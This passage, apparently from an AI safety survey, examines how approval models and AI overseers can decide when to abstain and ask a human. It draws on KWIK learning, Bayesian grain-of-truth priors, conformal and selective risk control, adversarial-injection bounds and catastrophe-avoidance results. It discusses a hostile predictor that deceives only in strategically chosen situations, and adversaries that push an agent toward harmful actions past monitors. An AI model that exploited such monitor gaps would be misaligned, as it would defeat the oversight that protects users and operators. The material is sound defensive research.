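Testing for disagreement takes computation as well as questions, because storing every surviving rule can require exponential memory. Balsubramani reports a test that avoids this storage and needs only two rounds of fitting. The learner finds the rule that best fits the labelled data, then the best-fitting rule that gives the opposite answer on the new input. If the second fits about as well as the first, the data don't determine the answer, and the learner abstains.

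This test also shows why very flexible models are a problem for KWIK learning. A large neural network can usually fit one additional example with either label, so it would fail the test on almost every new input. To answer anything, a learner has to exclude some hypotheses that fit the data, or at least give them little weight. The safety of its answers then depends on whether it has excluded the overseer's actual rule.

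### When the true rule is outside the class

Taylor and colleagues describe how a KWIK learner would handle the tank parable. One hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that the user cares about brightness. When a bright picture of an American tank arrives, the two hypotheses disagree, so the learner asks. Suppose instead that the class contains no hypothesis about the type of tank, only one about brightness and one about the sharpness of shadows, which both track sunshine. These hypotheses agree that the bright picture shows a Soviet tank, so the learner gives that answer without asking.

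The same thing can happen to the coding reviewer that chose between the "reversible", "in the project" and "named" rules. This time, the overseer approves an action only if it is both reversible and named, a rule that matches none of the three hypotheses.

The agent makes the same two proposals as in the earlier run. The overseer approves the requested change to a setting in another project, because it is reversible and named, and rejects the unrequested edit to a helper file. These are the same labels as before, so the learner is again left with only the "named" rule.

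The learner now approves any action that the user named, including deleting a data file that has no backup and posting a report to a public site. The overseer would reject both. The learner no longer abstains, so it receives no more labels that could correct it.

Which wrong rule survives depends on which actions arrive first. The overseer's rule is the same in every row of this table.

| The two questions | Overseer's answers | Surviving rule | Bad actions it approves | Good actions it blocks |
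|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested setting change, then unasked helper edit | approve, reject | named | requested deletion, requested public post | none |
| Requested setting change, then requested deletion | approve, reject | reversible | unasked helper edit, unasked setting change | none |
| Unasked setting change, then requested public post | reject, reject | in the project | unasked helper edit, both deletions | requested setting change |

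In all three cases, the learner has no uncertainty left after two queries with truthful answers. Agreement among the remaining hypotheses is evidence about the overseer only if at least one of them is good.

The limit on abstentions makes this worse because it holds even when the true rule is outside the class. A learner with three hypotheses can therefore ask at most two questions, even if it has learned nothing true.

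Enumeration can sometimes detect that the true rule is outside its hypothesis class. If a label contradicts every remaining hypothesis, the version space is empty, and the true rule can't have been in the class. This can happen with numerical outputs. In the earlier example, the line learner and the distance learner predicted 5/3 and 3 for the same input, so a label of 4 would have contradicted both. It can't happen with yes/no labels, because the learner asks only when its hypotheses disagree. At least one hypothesis then predicts "yes" and at least one predicts "no", so some hypothesis remains whichever answer the overseer gives.

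To trigger the alarm, the system needs labels for cases that the learner was willing to answer. Christiano's suggestion of sometimes consulting the overseer anyway would provide them. If the overseer checks the requested deletion, the answer contradicts the "named" rule, the version space becomes empty, and the designers learn that their class was too narrow. But if the system refers a random 1% of answered cases, an average of 99 bad actions will run before it refers one.

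Adding "reversible and named" as a fourth hypothesis would fix the example and require one more question, but the designers would have to think of that rule first. They could instead include all eight checklists that the three features allow. In the worst case, the learner would then have to ask about all six kinds of action missing from the log, which is no better than memorization. Broadening the class makes it more likely to include the true rule, but the learner may then need to ask too many questions.

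The assumption is harder to satisfy when the overseer is inconsistent, because each hypothesis must then predict a probability of approval. Taylor and colleagues point out that one hypothesis has to be well calibrated on every input. For the coding reviewer, this means that a single hypothesis has to give the right approval rate for every kind of action, including rare ones. Taylor and colleagues would prefer a learner that detects when none of its hypotheses can model a pattern and flags the affected predictions. Li and colleagues left the case where the true rule is outside the hypothesis class as an open problem.

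### Learning with a class that is only roughly right

A fairly simple remedy exists if the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Balsubramani describes a method that keeps every rule whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class, not only the rules with no errors on the training data. It answers when all the rules it keeps agree. In the coding example, "named" and "reversible" might both be right about nearly all the logged actions. The method would then keep both and abstain on the requested deletion, because they disagree about it.

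The margin within which the method keeps rules is

4 √( 2 (d ln(2me/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of labelled examples, δ is the permitted failure probability, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the eight checklists on three features, d is 3. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the margin is 33 percentage points, so the method has to keep many poor rules and will abstain often. With a million examples, it is 4 points. In return, under some further conditions, the method errs on the cases it answers no more often than the best rule in the class does on the same cases. This is a weaker promise than KWIK's, and it lapses once the agent's behaviour changes which actions arrive.

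*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) keeps KWIK's arbitrary sequence of inputs but allows even the best hypothesis in the class to have some approximation error. Suppose the class H is finite, the overseer gives each action a rating between 0 and 1, and one hypothesis is always within D of that rating. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has stayed within D of all the labels so far. If the remaining predictions span no more than 2D, the learner outputs their midpoint, which is within D of the good hypothesis and therefore within 2D of the true rating. If they span more than 2D, the learner abstains and sees the label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis because it can't be within D of both the highest and lowest predictions. The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

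For D = 0.1, this means that every answer is within 0.2 of the overseer's rating. This guarantee would not have helped the coding reviewer, because the "named" rule is right about most actions but gives a 1 to the requested deletion, which the overseer rates 0. D would therefore have to be 1, and every possible answer would count as accurate. This form of the guarantee suits a class whose best rule is slightly wrong everywhere, but an approval model's best rule may be right about almost all actions and completely wrong about a few rare ones.

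Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient learner in the relaxed sense still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues give the most severe case, in which the number of labels needed for linear rules may be exponential in the number of dimensions. Exactly linear rules without noise needed only one label per dimension. If the number doubled with each dimension, a rule with twenty features would need about a million labels instead of twenty.

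The route-finding example suggests why. The learner there inferred the cost of an edge it had never crossed by subtracting one observed cost from another. If each observed cost may differ from the linear rule by up to D, the two errors can add up to 2D, and the new edge's own cost may differ by another D, so the inference can be off by up to 3D. For an input a hundred times larger, the errors in the observed costs are multiplied by a hundred. A few labels no longer determine the answer for every combination of the labelled inputs, so the learner has to keep asking about inputs it could previously have worked out.

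*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) allows errors. It assigns a penalty to each mistake and each abstention, and limits the learner's regret, which is its total penalty minus that of the best option in hindsight. KWIK learning would be roughly the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite, except that a KWIK learner doesn't see the label after every round. Limiting regret doesn't require assuming that the class contains the true rule. But if every rule in the class approves some irreversible actions that the overseer would reject, a learner can do about as well as the best rule and still cause serious damage.

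### A grain of truth

A Bayesian learner can include a great many hypotheses and give most of them very little weight instead of excluding them outright. Taylor and colleagues suggest going further and replacing explicit hypotheses with a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries. They think useful guarantees may be possible if this distribution contains a grain of truth, meaning it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others.

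Let f be a complete set of answers, one for every possible query. Let P(f) be the probability that the good distribution gives it, and Q(f) the probability that the learner gives it. The learner has a grain of truth if, for every f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The number k is the inverse of the good distribution's share of the mixture, so if that share is a hundredth, k is 100. This condition is usefully weaker than realizability, because P only has to assign reasonable probabilities to the rules the overseer might be using, without identifying the correct one.

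The condition limits how badly the learner can do on labelled cases. Q gives any sequence of labels at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, so Q can fall behind P by at most log₂ k bits in total. If P gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.5, Q falls behind by 0.85 bits. Even if k is a million, this can happen only about 23 times unless Q does better than P on other cases. Because the limit grows only logarithmically with k, including many bad hypotheses raises it by fairly little.

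In the coding example, suppose the learner gives a weight of 0.33 to each of its three original rules and 0.01 to "reversible and named". After the same two questions, only "named" and "reversible and named" fit the answers, and their weights become about 97% and 3%. A learner that answers when it is 95% sure will approve the requested deletion. One that requires 99% will ask about it and learn the true rule. If the true rule had started with a weight of one in a million, the learner would have had to ask over a doubt of about three in a million. At that threshold it would also have to consider many other unlikely rules, including ones about weekdays. The grain of truth therefore makes the choice between a narrow class and a broad one easier but does not remove it.

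Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable, so any real system would need good approximations. The logarithmic bound also counts only cases for which the learner receives a label. It doesn't limit errors on other cases, and the system still has to choose which cases to label.

### Choosing questions for an opaque predictor

Christiano posed this choice as an open problem. In his scenario, a very good predictor of human answers handles many questions each day, and people have time to check only a few. Its users see its outputs but not the hypotheses behind them. Half its weight is on the intended model of the world, and the other half is on a hypothesis that makes identical predictions except in very few, strategically chosen situations. His example is the exotic possibility that the predictor's observations come from a simulation whose operator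 decides when the errors will occur, but he also wants worst-case guarantees for their own sake.

Here k is only 2, and a single label from one of the chosen situations would eliminate the bad hypothesis. Labels from other situations can't help, because the two hypotheses predict the same answers there. Suppose the predictor answers a million questions a day, one of which is from a chosen situation, and people check a hundred of them at random. They will take 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, to check a question from a chosen situation.

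The predictor's own uncertainty helps somewhat. In a chosen situation, the two halves disagree, so the output is close to 50%. But an inconsistent overseer also produces outputs near 50%. If one question in a hundred is like this, there are about 10,000 uncertain questions a day. Checking a hundred of them each day brings the average wait down to 100 days, a large improvement, but the system still faces about a hundred of the dangerous situations first. A joint distribution could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but only once someone has found the right questions to compare. Supposing an answer in one chosen situation would change the predictions for the others, whereas supposing the outcome of a coin flip would change nothing.

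Christiano hoped to find such situations before they arose by using active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that a learner that looks for the most ambiguous questions may end up with "weird" ones that reveal little about how people answer real ones. It mentions the remedy of asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of those that come up. The risk is greater if the mixture includes a hostile predictor, which could deliberately disagree about a question whose real purpose was to affect the person who read it.

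Jessica Taylor proposed a refinement in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system has n predictors. One is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is which. The system must deal with each question before it sees the next. If the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly, it asks the human, outputs the human's answer and updates every predictor's score. Otherwise, it outputs their consensus.

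A bad predictor can no longer determine what the human reads. A question that suits it has to come up naturally, and Taylor argues that such a question is unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system works properly. The scheme also needs no hypothesis class in the usual sense, since the good predictor can be any kind of program. Adding predictors can't make the group agree on a wrong answer as long as the good one still counts, but it does add questions. If every predictor gave definite answers and the human were perfectly consistent, each question would eliminate at least one predictor, so n predictors would lead to at most n − 1 questions. Taylor hopes for a similar bound in the realistic case of probabilities and noisy answers but doesn't prove one.

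Applied to Christiano's problem, the scheme would catch the bad hypothesis the first time one of the chosen situations arose, before the system acted on it. But the scheme has to consult the two halves of the mixture separately, which an opaque predictor doesn't allow. The disagreement may also come when the system can't wait for a person. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions are likely to come up and search among them for one on which the predictors disagree. This search has to be deliberately weak, without inspecting the predictors' internals or going through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could again turn up a question that a hostile predictor had designed.

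In 2021, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented a construction, with a proof, for an imitation learner, which copies how a human demonstrator acts. The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and asks for help when they disagree about probabilities. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and uses the remaining probability for asking the demonstrator. If three models put the chance of "approve" at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the learner approves with probability 0.3, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6. If the true model is in the set, a bad model can cause extra questions but can't make any action more likely than it is under the true model.

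The proof limits how much more likely an event can become when the learner acts in the demonstrator's place, and it shows that the learner's questions become rare over time. This is most of what Taylor hoped to prove, and it holds for demonstrators who act at random. The designers still have to set how many models count as plausible. Keeping more models makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also makes the learner ask more questions. The proof assumes that the original class contains a true model of the demonstrator, and the construction tracks far more models than a practical system could run.

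## Guarantees that allow some mistakes

In KWIK learning, a single wrong answer fails the run, whether it concerns a helper file or deleting data. Most overseers would accept a few wrong answers about helper files in exchange for far fewer questions. Several weaker guarantees allow some wrong answers, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the feedback and the inputs.

### Putting a price on errors

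Suppose an error costs c and a query costs q. A model that is right with probability p pays c(1 − p) on average for answering, so it should answer only if

p > 1 − q/c.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote in 1957 and 1970 about classifiers that may decline to answer. If an error does as much harm as a thousand interruptions, then c = 1000q and the threshold is 0.999.

Small calibration errors matter when probabilities are this close to 1. Suppose the reviewer reports 99.95% confidence for a group of actions but is right 99.5% of the time. That gap is less than half a percentage point, yet the expected loss from answering is 5q per action, five times the loss from asking. The problem is also hard to detect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the developers need about 3,000 labelled cases without a single error.

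Losses also differ between actions. If wrongly approving a helper-file edit has a loss of only 2q, the approval threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer should approve the edit at its estimate of 0.7. For deleting a data file, the loss might be 1000q for a wrong approval and 5q for a wrong rejection. The reviewer should then approve if the overseer's chance of approving is above 0.999, reject if it is below 0.2, and ask in between. A single threshold for all actions leads to too many questions about edits or too few about deletions.

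Chow's rule takes p as given, so it doesn't protect against a confident extrapolation in which p is wrong. It is also based only on the current case, so it gives no extra value to a query whose answer would settle later cases.

### Spending a limited number of mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allow the learner up to k mistakes and ask how few abstentions it needs. KWIK learning is the case where k = 0.

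They compare the problem to a puzzle about dropping eggs. You have two identical eggs and a 100-storey building, and want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a drop. With only one egg, you would have to go up one floor at a time. With two, you can drop the first from every tenth floor and, when it breaks, use the second to check the nine floors below, one at a time. The learner's allowed mistake is like the first egg, which can break without ending the search.

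Suppose there are 100 candidate rules. With no mistakes allowed, enumeration may abstain 99 times. With one allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules predict each label. If the minority has at least ten rules, it abstains, and the answer eliminates at least ten. If the minority is smaller, the learner sides with the majority. If that turns out to be wrong, fewer than ten rules are left, and enumeration can finish the job without another mistake. The bound is

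(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)),

which for k = 1 is 2√100 = 20 abstentions. Adjusting the cutoff as the rules dwindle lowers this to about √200, or 14. A learner that always followed the majority would never abstain and would make at most six mistakes.

Allowing one mistake therefore reduces the number of questions by about 80, but the learner risks that mistake exactly when only a few rules disagree with the rest. If three rules out of a hundred predict that the overseer would reject deleting the data file, the learner approves the deletion anyway. The number of rules that predict rejection doesn't measure how serious the action is.

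For some classes, the learner can choose which way to be wrong. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that suits the checklists from the previous section, where the overseer approves an action only if it has every feature on an unknown list. If an action lacks a feature that the learner knows is on the list, the learner rejects it. Otherwise it looks at the missing features it is still unsure about:

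- If there are none, it approves.
- If there is one, it asks, and the answer settles whether that feature is on the list.
- If there are two or more, it rejects. If the overseer would have approved, none of those features can be on the list.

Each question settles one feature, and each mistake settles at least two. With 40 features, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, all of them false alarms, and if it makes M mistakes, it asks at most 40 − 2M questions. Another version makes at most 13 mistakes but may ask up to 60 questions. A KWIK learner could need more than a million questions for the same checklist.

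Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone's dimension gives the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class. When at most k mistakes are allowed, it equals the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee. For the four rules about how many files an edit may touch, that total is three with no mistakes allowed and two with one. For each output it could give, their optimal algorithm computes the largest value the dimension could have afterwards, then picks the output for which that value is smallest.

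The true rule may also differ from the best rule in the class on up to l inputs. For some classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times can then be forced into at least l mistakes. If an overseer's judgments include a few unusual exceptions, the learner may therefore make one mistake per exception unless it keeps asking indefinitely.

### When only questions bring labels

These algorithms receive the correct label after every case, including those they answered, but an approval model usually receives it only after a query. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study learning from labels that arrive only after a query in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. They don't assume that any candidate rule predicts every label correctly, and they let candidates abstain too. They compare the learner with the candidate that abstains least among those that make no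 mistakes, such as "follow the 'named' rule for reversible actions and ask about the rest". A mistake-free candidate always exists because the class includes one that abstains on everything.

The learner keeps every candidate it hasn't caught in a mistake. If all of them give the same output, the learner gives it too, because the competitor is among them. If they differ, the learner asks with a small probability p, and otherwise gives one of their answers. These random questions resemble the checks Christiano suggested, except that the learner never checks a unanimous answer. As with those checks, at a rate of 1%, an average of 99 mistakes get through before a question exposes a bad candidate. Over a million steps, the learner asks up to about 10,000 more questions than its competitor.

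In general, mistakes can grow as T^μ over T steps if extra questions grow as T^(1−μ), for a μ between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and the number of candidates, a million steps could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra questions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra questions. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates, even when the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

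### Choosing a threshold from data

Stronger guarantees are possible if future cases resemble past ones. In selective classification, developers set a confidence threshold above which a trained model answers. They can measure the model's selective risk on labelled cases held out of training. If later cases come from the same distribution, this measurement is a good estimate of the risk in use.

Conformal prediction uses such held-out cases, called calibration cases, to produce a set of possible labels. For each calibration case, the developers compute a score for how badly the true label fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model gave that label. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new action, the model outputs every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. The reviewer can answer if this set contains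 only "approve" or only "reject", and ask otherwise.

The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and 90 of those ranks are within the cutoff. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so is a fixed list that has been randomly shuffled. A log of edits followed by an agent's first deletion is not exchangeable, because the deletion could only have come last.

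Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee is an average over all cases, not just the ones the reviewer answers. Suppose the set contains both labels for 800 of 1,000 actions. Those sets are always correct, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 200 actions, and the reviewer would be wrong on half the cases it answered.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) directly controls the error rate on answered cases. Its models judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user chooses a risk α, the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and a failure probability δ. The procedure then has four steps.

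1. Collect human labels for a calibration set, typically 500 cases.
2. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. From this count, compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, using the exact binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the limit stays at or below α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then agrees with people on a fraction of at least 1 − α of the cases it answers. Unlike the conformal guarantee, which averages over possible calibration sets, this one holds with high probability for the set the developers collected.

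To answer more cases, Jung and colleagues improved the confidence score. They showed the judge examples of several annotators' preferences, asked it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaged the predictions. For GPT-4-turbo on one chat benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. They also arranged the judges in a cascade, where a cheap model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise the case goes to a stronger one.

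They tested the method on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, using 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4-turbo answered whenever its stated confidence was above 0.9, it covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. The calibrated cascade met the target in 90.8% of splits, in line with the 90% guaranteed by δ = 0.1, while covering 55.7% of cases. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the cascade succeeded in 91.0% of splits and covered 63.2% of cases. These judges are now several generations old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

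The level of agreement the procedure can certify depends on the size of the calibration set. If a judge answers all 500 cases without a disagreement, the procedure with δ = 0.1 can certify about 99.5% agreement. Certifying the 99.9% that Chow's rule required above would take at least 2,302 cases, again without a disagreement.

The judge's abstentions also seem to reflect disagreement among people more than gaps in its knowledge. Annotators agreed with the majority 90.2% of the time on the cases it answered and 81.5% of the time on those it declined. Abstaining when people disagree is sensible for judging chatbots, but it is more like asking about helper files, where the labels are noisy, than asking about the data file, where they are missing.

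The third step fails when the inputs shift, because the binomial calculation assumes that calibration cases and future cases have the same chance of disagreement. Suppose the coding reviewer gives 0.99 to both ordinary edits and the unrequested deletion, and developers calibrate it on 500 edits, all of which it gets right. The procedure certifies 99.5% agreement. If the agent then starts tidying up disks and one answered action in ten is such a deletion, agreement falls to about 90%. The procedure doesn't detect the change, because the deletions pass the threshold with the same score as the edits.

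Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by calibrating on some chatbots' answers and testing on those of others. The target still held in more than 90% of the splits, with slightly lower coverage. But this shift is mild, since the conversations came from the same source and only the chatbots differed. The result is therefore little evidence that the target would hold for a kind of action missing from the calibration set.

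### When an adversary adds inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) keeps the fixed distribution for ordinary inputs but lets an adversary insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against it, but abstaining counts against it only on ordinary inputs. The true rule must be in the class, and all labels are correct, even on inserted inputs.

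For an approval model, the adversary could be a malicious web page that leads the agent to propose strange actions. An overseer would want to hear about these, so it is reasonable, up to a point, not to penalize the model for abstaining on them. But under the theory there would also be no penalty if the adversary caused a million queries, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often after only fifty prompts.

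Suppose the overseer approves an edit if it changes at most a certain fraction of a file. The class of such threshold rules has VC dimension 1, but an adversary who chooses every edit can always propose one between the largest approved so far and the smallest rejected. A KWIK learner would have to keep asking forever, and a learner that had to predict instead could be wrong every time.

If ordinary edits are spread evenly over all sizes and the learner knows this, it can do much better. While the undecided range is wide, it guesses, choosing the label that the larger part of the range supports, so each wrong guess at least halves the range. After about 20 wrong guesses, the range is less than a millionth of its original width. Ordinary edits almost never fall into so narrow a range, so the learner can abstain on every edit in it and still label almost all ordinary edits, however many edits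 the adversary places there.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension d. They measure how much remains undecided among the surviving rules V by

Θ(V) = Σ βᵏ ρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d,

where ρₖ(V) is the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. For the edit-size example, Θ is 1 + β times the width of the undecided range. Given a new input, the learner computes what Θ would become under each label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value.

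Each mistake then cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 1 and both T and β equal to a million, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and an expected number of such abstentions no greater than two. The bound for the original algorithm by Goel and colleagues grew with d² instead of d. Heinzler (2025) corrected inaccuracies in their argument and extended the approach to noisy labels for threshold rules in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*.

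These guarantees require knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs, which developers rarely do. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner without this knowledge does far worse, even in some classes of VC dimension 1. In their example, an input is positive only if it lies on a hidden path through a large tree. The adversary divides T inputs into √T blocks and makes one random block the ordinary one. Within a block, each input has about one chance in √T of being positive, so a learner that guesses "negative" is wrong with roughly that probability. Abstaining counts as an error if the input is ordinary, which has the same probability because one block in √T is ordinary. Either choice adds about 1/√T expected errors per input, or on the order of √T in total. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000, whereas a learner that knows the distribution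 needs to make only a few dozen errors.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that requires no such knowledge and covers every class of finite VC dimension. It assumes the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Over T inputs, mistakes and charged abstentions each grow roughly as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million inputs, ignoring other factors. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to the order of √(dT) and proved no learner can improve on this rate.

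A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't rely on frequencies from its history, because the adversary can distort them. If the adversary inserts thousands of copies of an input whose label the learner already knows, the undecided share of the history shrinks towards zero, even though the ordinary inputs are as undecided as before. Blanchard and colleagues instead count the undecided sets of past inputs without dividing by the length of the history. They show that only a few of the inputs in any history would have caused an abstention if they had arrived last. The ordinary inputs are exchangeable among themselves, so the latest of them is unlikely to be one of those few. Unlike conformal prediction, this argument doesn't require the inserted inputs to be exchangeable.

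An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle. The guarantee for a known distribution still holds against it, but when the distribution is unknown, existing guarantees require the class of rules to have additional structure, as linear rules do. Yu and Blanchard posed the general case as an open question.

These learners also need to be told when an answer was wrong, and an approval model may not get that feedback. Their bounds on the number of mistakes depend on it, because if nobody notices a mistake, the learner eliminates no rules and can make the same mistake again. Even with full feedback, a bound of 48 mistakes would offer little protection if each one deleted a data file.

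### When a mistake can't be undone

For such cases, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the probability of completing the whole run without catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes these probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The aim is for the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero.

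An agent can't decide when to ask unless an answer in one situation says something about others. The paper therefore assumes what it calls local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If x and x′ are close, copying in x what the mentor did in x′ is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in x.

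This assumption is not enough by itself. For any agent that asks questions at a rate that falls to zero, there are situations in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run. The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn about one section from an answer about another.

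Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and that L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 is about one in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. Classes of finite Littlestone dimension qualify, because a learner can make a limited number of mistakes on any sequence. Classes of finite VC dimension also qualify if the inputs are not too concentrated on a few situations. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learner, which gets its labels from occasional random questions to the mentor. Before acting, the algorithm looks for the nearest situation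 in which the mentor took the action the learner proposes. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor. The standard learner makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

The gap between the agent's chance and the mentor's then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension and a million steps, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000. With ten dimensions, they come to 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent would ask on most steps and still have no useful guarantee. A reviewer that reads commands and code would need far more than ten dimensions.

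Local generalization can fail in cases like the unrequested deletion. Its text is close to that of harmless operations, but an agent that copied what the overseer allowed for those would destroy the data. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know the right description of a situation, only how far apart situations are under that description, and suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could measure this. The detector would have to measure the differences that affect safety, so that it places the deletion far from the harmless operations.

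In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents whose actions determine which situations they face next. They give the example of a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). Without help, the agent cannot tell them apart. Many earlier guarantees compare an agent's performance only with the best still achievable from its current position, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and followed their own path. They also reduce the number of questions needed to avoid catastrophe, but the same kind of calculation still gives about 530,000 questions for ten dimensions and a million steps.

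*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that needs no distance measure. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very bad reward of −L. As it collects good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour is safe, while anything new might still lead to −L. Suppose L = 100 and a familiar plan is worth 0.9. A new plan would be worth 1 if it went well, but it has a 1% chance of leading to −100 from then on. Its expected value is −0.01, so the agent stays with the familiar plan. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

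The agent also follows a mentor at random times, to learn strategies it would not try by itself. The probability of starting such a period falls as t^(−1/3), reaching 1% at the millionth step. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. They also prove that when the agent follows its own plans, it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. For example, if "deletes a file that has no backup" is simple enough, and no mentor ever does it, the agent won't either.

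Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with a 2018 method by Saunders and colleagues, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a model trained on that person's decisions can take over. The person has to recognize every catastrophe, whereas a mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. But once a mentor has deleted a file without a backup, even for a good reason, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same for a bad reason. The proof also assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment. A universal prior, which mixes all computable environments, would make this plausible, but it is incomputable, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

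## Detectors that score how unfamiliar an input is

The guarantees described so far require a known class of rules, a stable distribution or a trustworthy measure of distance. Developers of a large approval model usually have none of these, but they can attach a novelty detector to the model. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and sends the input to the overseer if the score is above a threshold.

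Developers usually set the threshold from familiar data alone. They score familiar inputs held out of training and choose a value that, say, 5% of the scores exceed. The false-alarm rate is then about 5% as long as familiar inputs keep coming from the same source. They can't set the miss rate this way because they would need examples of novel inputs that haven't arrived yet.

### Output confidence

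The cheapest detector reads the approval model's own output. A classifier computes a number f_k for each label k and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r), summing over all labels r.

A model's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes using a threshold on such a score to separate familiar inputs from outliers, with low confidence counting as a sign of novelty. The main alternative is entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. With two labels, both scores rank inputs by novelty in the same order, because entropy falls whenever the larger probability rises. With three labels, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

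A reward model gives each response a score that is not a probability, so it has a confidence only when it compares two responses. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer a response with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so a gap of 4 points means 98% confidence. Training another model to get higher rewards therefore raises the reward model's confidence that the new responses are better than the old ones, whether or not people would agree.

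Confidence can rise as an input gets further from the data. Suppose a reviewer decides whether an agent may delete leftover build files, and sees only x, the number of days since anyone opened the file. In the log, x runs from 0 to 20, and the overseer tends to approve deleting the older files. A logistic model fitted to these decisions might be

p(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2(x − 10))).

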